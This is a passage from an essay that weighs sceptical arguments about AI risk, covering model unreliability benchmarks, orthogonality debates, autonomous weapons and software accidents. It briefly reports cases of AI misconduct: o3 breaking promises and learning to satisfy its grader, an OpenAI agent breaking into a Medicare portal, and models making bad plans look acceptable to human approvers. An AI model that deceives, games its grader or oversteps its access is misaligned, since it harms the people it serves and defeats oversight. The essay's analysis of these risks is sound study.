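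Brendan Dixon, a software architect, makes the broader claim that "without meaning, there is no mind; there is no 'reasoning.'" His article *Fearing the Terminator*, in Mind Matters, replies to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Language models split text into tokens, often only three or four characters long, so "therapist" might become "thera" and "pist". They represent each token by a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the numbers so that related tokens have similar lists. Dixon argues that tokens mostly have no meaning, so a model can learn only which ones go together.

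But a whole can have a meaning that its parts lack. The individual letters of "therapist" mean nothing, yet people who read them in sequence understand the word. Dixon himself describes how models pick up patterns of patterns, from the order of words in a sentence to an author's voice. And if "no reasoning" is a prediction, language models should fail at problems that people can solve only by reasoning. Their results in research mathematics contradict this.

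### Failures that people would not make

The best evidence for the ability argument comes from experiments in which a model does something impressive and then fails at something that ought to be easier. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why such cases matter. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. It works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways, so anyone who answers certain key questions correctly has almost certainly grasped the concept. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it can pass the exam without grasping the concept. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

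"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But when they had to use a concept they had correctly defined, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They were also wrong about 27% of the time when judging whether something was an example (an error score of 0.55, where 1 means guessing). GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that it didn't rhyme.

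Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models whether the examples they had just produced fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, but the newer o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, so the inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models. Other differences from people have lasted longer. *CogGym* (2026) repeated published psychology experiments on recent models and found that the models' judgements still matched people's much less closely than people's judgements matched one another's. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also tended to go wrong on the same experiments as each other.

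Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, looked for the simplest tasks that leading models still get wrong. Their 544 questions are easy for people. One example is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in families of four variants, and built each family around a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries. They then tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Because the researchers chose questions that models had already failed, the figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. They still show that a model able to do a task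 may not do it reliably.

A test of everyday office work gives similar results, and it also bears on Saba's claim that a language model can't tell when it has completed one step of a plan. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes how agents had to do jobs such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, working from disorganized emails, receipts and outdated records. The best agent finished 62.5% of the jobs. If Saba were right, it should have finished hardly any, since most of them take several steps and each step depends on the last. It still failed more often than an employer would accept from a person.

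### What unreliability prevents and what it doesn't

Unreliability protects against some dangers. Suppose a system gets each step of a plan right 97% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. It will complete a 20-step plan about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰) and a 100-step plan about 5% of the time. Huemer doubted that a machine would carry out the long and complicated plan needed to exterminate humanity, and this calculation supports his doubt.

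A system is more likely to succeed at a long task if it can notice a mistake and try again. If each try has a 3% chance of failing and the system gets two tries at each step, both fail 0.09% of the time (0.03 × 0.03), and it completes 100 steps about 91% of the time. So unreliability protects us mainly when mistakes are hard for the system to notice or impossible for it to undo, for example because the first failure alerts people who then shut it down.

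Other kinds of harm require only one success. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in a piece of software each time it looks, and the attempts are independent, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 500 attempts. The failed attempts matter little, because the agent can test whether a flaw works. Mathematics is similar, since a proof checker rejects any proof with a false step. According to Newsweek's *The Myth Buster*, Brooks now regards language models as masterful bullshitters, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. That fault is serious in an adviser, but it matters much less in a system that makes thousands of guesses and keeps the one that passes a test.

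Kelly and colleagues found that their five best models scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, but averaged 86% when every try had to succeed. An attacker can often make do with occasional success, but anyone who uses AI to guard against attacks needs it to succeed every time. Adding another model as a second guard may help less than hoped if the two make the same mistakes, as the models in *CogGym* tended to.

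Uneven ability also makes it harder to know what a system can do. We judge people by samples of their work and would normally assume that someone who can't count coffee mugs can't do advanced mathematics either. That inference fails for language models. A sceptic who sees a silly mistake may underestimate the system, and an engineer who sees a brilliant proof may trust it with a job it will botch.

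### When success does not count as understanding

A sceptic can accept all the successes and reply that none of them involves *real* understanding. Bender and Koller considered such a case in advance. Some translation programs learn from texts in two languages without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs became as accurate as those that learn from paired sentences, this would seem to contradict their view that form alone can't teach meaning. They concluded instead that accurate translation may not require understanding.

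The ability argument depends on there being dangerous things that a machine can't do without understanding. Perhaps proving theorems and finding weaknesses in cryptography don't require understanding, but each such concession leaves fewer tasks to support the argument. If the sceptic says the same about everything a machine succeeds at, "understanding" ends up with Searle's meaning, in which a machine can lack it and still behave exactly as if it had it. Dixon comes close to this when he allows that language models capture relationships that approximate meaning well enough "to be useful", and they can be just as useful to somebody breaking into a server.

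A sceptic can avoid this by naming in advance a task that machines will not manage. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, was a good attempt. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and for a time no model matched them. Its makers wrote on the test's website that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the leading models, but they have since crossed out those two words. Visual puzzles and long stretches of unsupervised work are better candidates today. But expecting machines to keep failing at them is a forecast about engineering, which the Chinese room argument can't support.

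## Sceptics who accept the danger but explain it differently

Some sceptics see great ability as a reason to worry less. They argue that a machine able to outwit humanity would have to know a great deal about people, including what they meant when they gave it a goal, so it would not cause a disaster nobody wanted by following a badly worded instruction. This objection is stronger than the popular one because it doesn't depend on machines staying weak.

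### Wouldn't a clever machine know what we meant?

Russell's *Human Compatible* has several stories about machines that reach a stated goal by terrible means. David Leslie's review in *Nature*, *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019), cites a machine that deacidifies the oceans in a way that asphyxiates humanity, a household robot that roasts the pet cat for a hungry child, and a medical system that gives everyone tumours to find a cancer cure quickly. "One struggles to identify any intelligence here," Leslie wrote. Russell counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, and Leslie thought this definition had led Russell into absurdity.

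Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligent". The ocean machine would suffocate everyone whether or not we called it intelligent. To be reassured, we need a reason to think that a machine able to carry out such a plan would not choose it.

In *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised Russell's example of a climate system that is assigned to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and settles on reducing the human population to zero. She objected that Russell and Bostrom imagine a machine with better social skills than any human that still lacks common sense. In her view, human intelligence is a tightly integrated system that can't be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self. She argued that a generally intelligent machine would develop its objectives along with its other abilities, through contact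 with human society and culture, and that the values and social judgment it acquired would restrain it.

Mitchell borrowed an illustration from Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Our neurons do elaborate calculations, but we can't use them to add up a grocery bill, and Hofstadter suspected that a thinking program would have no better access to the circuits underneath it. This held for early chatbots, which often got long multiplications wrong although their chips did billions of calculations a second. But later chatbots can write a short program and run it. A machine can therefore combine broad abilities with a computer's speed, which weakens the case that broad intelligence comes with human limitations, a claim Mitchell herself said she couldn't prove.

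Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, made the objection more exact by reducing the argument that AI might wipe out humanity to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think the conclusion doesn't follow, because "intelligence" means something different in each. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence of the human kind to escape human control, and that this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis, in their view, holds only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal.

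A chess program that knows nothing beyond its 64 squares can't threaten humanity, even if it plays better than any person. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a more advanced chess machine, which works out that it would win more if it secured computing power and electricity for itself. Müller and Cannon reply that this machine is already reasoning about things outside the game, and they ask why it should stop there. An adult playing against a child can also think beyond the game, and may decide to let the child win. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary that believers in AI risk allow a superhuman Go program to have thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but seem to rule out thoughts such as that stabbing a human hurts, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

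In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answered that the argument for AI risk does not depend on such a line. The Go machine can consider everything on both lists. It can know that stabbing people hurts them and that killing everyone would leave less pleasure in the world. But it chooses its actions by how many games they win, so these facts give it no reason to stop. A better understanding of people makes the probabilities in its expected-score calculation more accurate but does not change the scores.

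Con artists understand very well what their victims want. The late version of OpenAI's o3 is a small example from a real system. It had read that the company's leaders preferred honesty, and it still usually broke its promise.

If the machine reconsidered its goal, it would have to judge any alternative by its present goal, because it has no other standard. Häggström imagines a machine that maximises paperclips and considers protecting ecosystems instead. It calculates which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always the goal it already has. It would switch only in odd cases, for example if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it changed its goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did.

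Müller and Cannon can point out that people revise their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds. Häggström suspects that people can do this because they have no clear final goals. He admits that his answer is partly circular, since it assumes that a machine could have a stable final goal. The objection would succeed if objective moral truths existed, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and if knowing them compelled the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions, and even if all three held, we might not be safe. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace human brains with matter that produced pleasure more efficiently, a possibility Bostrom discusses in *Superintelligence*.

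A more modest form of the objection survives. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against treating it as evidence that hostile AI is likely. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik J. Larson similarly argues that we learn less about AI from Bostrom's paperclip machine than about our own intuitions and fears. The goals of real systems depend on how people build them. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they seldom take a request as literally as the robot that roasted the cat. Mitchell's idea that machines would absorb our values along with our culture is more plausible for them than for a machine with a single goal that somebody typed in. But this is a forecast about the results of training,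 and the o3 experiments show that training can also teach a model to prioritise satisfying its grader.

Müller and Cannon also think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage, perhaps on a catastrophic scale, if people designed or used it badly.

### Devices no cleverer than a toaster

Luciano Floridi agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing, but he doesn't infer that they will stay limited. In the letter that Searle answered in The New York Review of Books, Floridi wrote that ordinary devices outperform us at more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster". This is largely because people have rebuilt the world to suit them. A warehouse robot might be useless in a family kitchen, but it can move thousands of parcels in a building where barcodes label every shelf and painted lines mark every route. For Floridi, the pressing problem is what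 such devices can gradually achieve as we adapt our surroundings to them. On this view, a program can become more dangerous without being changed. When a hospital moves its paper records online, software that couldn't reach them before can copy or delete them.

Floridi doesn't expect this to lead to superintelligence. His 2016 essay *Should we be afraid of AI?* compares the future of AI to a dark room, where turning on the light and avoiding the furniture is more sensible than panicking about monsters. The subtitle calls true AI "utterly implausible". His example of the state of the art was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after 16 hours because it had picked up Holocaust denial and praise of Hitler from Twitter users. Floridi thought Tay worked no better than kitchen paper, which soaks up whatever it touches.

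Systems that prove research theorems are far more capable than Tay, though Floridi could say that they are still only very good toasters. In that case, the implausibility of true AI is not reassuring. If devices with no intelligence can surpass us at one task after another, Floridi needs some other reason to think they won't surpass us at the dangerous ones.

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) was more worried about misplaced trust. Recommendation engines suggest what people should read, watch and buy, and even whom they should date. People tend to accept the suggestions because they have nothing to compare them with, and the engine then learns from their choices. If it recommends a mediocre book and thousands of people buy it for that reason, the sales count as evidence that people like it, so the engine recommends it more. After enough rounds, nobody can tell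 how much the engine is measuring people's tastes and how much it is shaping them. Lanier called the result "a mass incompetence, as opposed to Skynet", the computer network that attacks humanity in the Terminator films.

Lanier also thought that fear of AI distracts us from the devices that would do the damage. He imagined small assassination drones that anyone could make cheaply with a 3-D printer. In his view, it makes little difference whether terrorists, teenagers, an AI or a random process sends them out, because the problem is the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world. Controls on drones would help in every case, but who or what directs the drones matters once people defend themselves, because drones that fly at random don't search for a way round a barrier. Lanier set the AI aside because, he said in 2014, no algorithm was good enough to run such a campaign "for the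 time being". Russell's remark that the real concern is high-quality decisions was published as a reply to Lanier.

In *No, Artificial Intelligence is not Conscious*, an essay published in The Atlantic in June 2026, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang calls generative AI "harmful enough when we understand it as a conventional technology". A language model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, and nobody thinks that this brings either man back to life. Chiang argues that the "helpful AI chatbot" is just as fictional. The model writes that character's lines and the user supplies the other character's. People who forget this may blame the chatbot character for what happens instead of whoever is responsible.

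Chiang also fears that people who take moral questions to chatbots will lose the habit of moral reasoning, according to a critical blog post, *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness*. The post objects that a chatbot's advice need not weaken anyone's judgment more than a friend's would. The effect depends on how often people ask and whether they think about the answer, and researchers could study both without deciding whether the chatbot is conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, also doubts that computation produces consciousness, but thinks building AI that merely seems conscious is a bad idea.

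### Weapons that can't read intentions

Bishop is more alarmed than Floridi or Lanier. He thinks computers will always lack understanding but may still threaten humanity's existence, because armies will let them decide when to shoot. International humanitarian law requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, keep their response proportionate, and judge whether force is necessary. Bishop doubts that current or foreseeable AI can reliably do any of these things.

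He quotes an example from a Human Rights Watch report. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. A human could tell from her fear and the children's game that nobody meant any harm, and would hold fire. An autonomous weapon might detect only two armed individuals and a person running towards it, and attack.

The experts quoted in the report think that a machine would need emotions of its own to understand people's emotions. This is doubtful, since software might learn from examples to recognise a toy gun or the fear in somebody's voice. But Bishop would still be right about the danger if armies deployed the weapon while it still made the mistake. Its lack of understanding would then have got the family killed, which contradicts the claim that machines without understanding are harmless.

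### Two accidents without malice

Knight Capital's $440 million loss in 2012 shows how much harm a program can do without malice or intelligence. Knight's software split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the stock market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that a technician installing an update had missed one of eight servers. The update reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, and on the missed server the switch still turned it on. The old function no longer tracked whether it had completed an order, so it kept buying and selling. It made about four million trades in 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. Knight's engineers made matters worse by removing the update from the seven servers that were working, which started the old function there too.

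This software did not understand money, and it was so expensive because it failed to detect that it had finished. Saba thought a machine would need exactly this ability, to know when a step is complete, before it could be dangerous.

In the other case, the runaway price of the book about flies, both programs worked as designed. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a scholarly book from 1992. He worked out their pricing rules from the daily changes. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Eisen guessed that the second seller had no copy and would have to buy one to fill an order.

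Each rule makes sense alone, but together they multiply the price in every round:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

At one round of repricing a day, a book that starts at $100 passes $23 million in 52 days. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before the cheaper one fell to about $106, presumably because somebody had noticed. Prices would have drifted down if the second multiplier had been below about 1.0017, but neither seller could have known that without knowing the other's rule.

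Nobody had to buy the book, so the result was absurd but harmless. Bishop tells the story because he fears the same kind of loop between armed machines. In 2010, South Korea installed robots with machine guns along its border with North Korea, though people in a nearby command centre operated them. Bishop imagines the North deploying its own robots in response, until two largely automatic armies face each other and a minor incursion grows into a nuclear confrontation. If each side answered an attack with 10% more force than it had received, the force would double after about seven replies.

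The Knight Capital case refutes "no understanding, no danger" if danger means serious harm, but neither case shows that AI could threaten humanity as a whole. The trading program did nothing to stop the engineers from switching it off, and its behaviour got worse because they made a mistake, not because it had evaded them. It had no plan of the kind Huemer thought extinction would require. A threat to everyone would need either a far more competent system with the wrong objective, or a crude one in control of something that can already kill on that scale, such as nuclear weapons. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm. Bishop's scenario requires armies to remove people like Petrov from the decision, or to leave them too little time to make it.

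### What each view would have us guard against

The choice of safeguard depends on where the danger comes from. Lanier would control the drones, whoever or whatever flies them, and his worry about recommendation engines is a reason to test their advice before relying on it. Bishop would keep people in charge of weapons. Chiang's view implies that we should hold the people behind a chatbot responsible. Russell wants developers to make sure that a capable system doesn't pursue the wrong objective, which is a danger even if its owners are decent and careful.

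These concerns are mostly compatible, and a single incident can involve several of them. When OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, Floridi could point to the agent's surroundings, since the interface it used was open to the public. Lanier could ask why the agent had access to the open internet. On Chiang's view, the company is responsible, not the agent. Russell could ask whether the agent's training had rewarded finishing a task without penalising a break-in. All four could be right, and fixing any one of these faults might have prevented the breach.

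People still disagree about priorities. Lanier called the concern with autonomous algorithms "a massive misdirection", and Leslie, in a passage excerpted by Book Marks, praised Russell's account of how people misuse AI today but rejected the idea of a "second intelligent species". Mind Matters' *Santa Fe Prof Dissects End-of-World Super-AI Claims* (2022) reports Mitchell's observation that people worried about science-fiction risks and those worried about everyday ones seldom talk to each other. If misuse were the only danger, keeping powerful systems in trustworthy hands would be enough. Russell's argument implies that it isn't, because a system can do harm that its owners never wanted.

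The two groups also need each other's findings. Bishop wants a person to approve an attack, and many plans for controlling capable AI also rely on human approval. Lanier observes that people tend to accept what a program tells them, which is a problem for both. An officer who approves every target the computer suggests adds little protection, and a model that has learned to get high ratings from its grader may be good at making a bad plan look acceptable. Human approval is a safeguard only if the person has enough time and independent information to refuse.
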